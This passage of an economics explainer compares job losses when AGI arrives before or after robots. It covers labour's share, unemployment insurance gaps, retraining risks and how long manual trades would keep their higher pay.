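This suggests that AGI would cause more sudden change than robots, because companies can copy software much faster than they can build robots. If robots came first, drivers and warehouse workers would lose their jobs over many years, but AGI could then take over the remaining office work very quickly. In the model, labour's share would drop from 92% to 10% with little warning. If AGI came first, office workers would have little time to adjust, but labour would keep most of its share until factories had built enough robots.

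The deployment-first order therefore delays the first large job losses, while wages take longer to become a small part of the economy under the intelligence-first order. This longer period of substantial wages seems more valuable to governments, because payroll taxes pay for much of social insurance. Governments could use the time to prepare other sources of income for people. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. The intelligence-first order has less of an advantage if AGI makes robot production much faster.

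If general intelligence came before robots, the first losses would still be hard to insure. American unemployment insurance generally pays only people with recent earnings, so it does little for graduates who haven't found a first job. Subsidies for first jobs would help them more directly. Older office workers could more easily get through a gap in pay. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in the occupations most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those in occupations with no measured exposure, such as cooks and dishwashers, according to Anthropic. People who lost manual jobs to robots would usually have less money to fall back on.

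Retraining is risky in either order. If robots came first, a driver who lost his job to one might spend two years learning bookkeeping just before AGI arrived. If AGI came first, an accountant who retrained as a plumber would at least be moving towards work that machines took over later. Kording and Marinescu recommend slowing automation and using the time to invest in equipment and buildings for physical work. Marinescu told Penn Today that an economy with more in-person work will need more places such as coffee shops and restaurants. But slowing automation gets more expensive the longer it lasts. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government that limits automation to maximise wage growth eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have allowed.

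### Whether manual trades are a safe refuge

In the model, the rise in manual pay that follows AGI disappears once robots do nine times as much physical work as people. More than half of it is gone by the time they do three times as much. If robots now do 1% as much physical work as people, their number would have to double about ten times for them to do nine times as much. The 1% figure is probably too high, since Anthropic found robots cost-competitive for only 0.3% of physical tasks. Ten doublings would take five years if the number of robots doubled every six months, ten years if it doubled every year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years.

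An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. At the fastest of these rates, an accountant who started one when AGI arrived would qualify just as the high pay ended. At the middle rate, she would get about five years of high pay. A trade is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who is 55, but a risky one for a 20-year-old who needs it to last a whole career.

Jobs repairing old buildings should last longer than jobs assembling new ones in a factory. Robots could take over jobs with fixed surroundings, such as sorting parcels, before AGI arrives.

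Even trades that robots can't do depend on customers. The model assumes that somebody buys the extra output, but the buyers may be different people in different places. If insurance clerks lose their jobs, they will put off buying new kitchens, and a plumber in a town full of insurance offices could lose work while data centre builders hundreds of miles away can't find enough plumbers.
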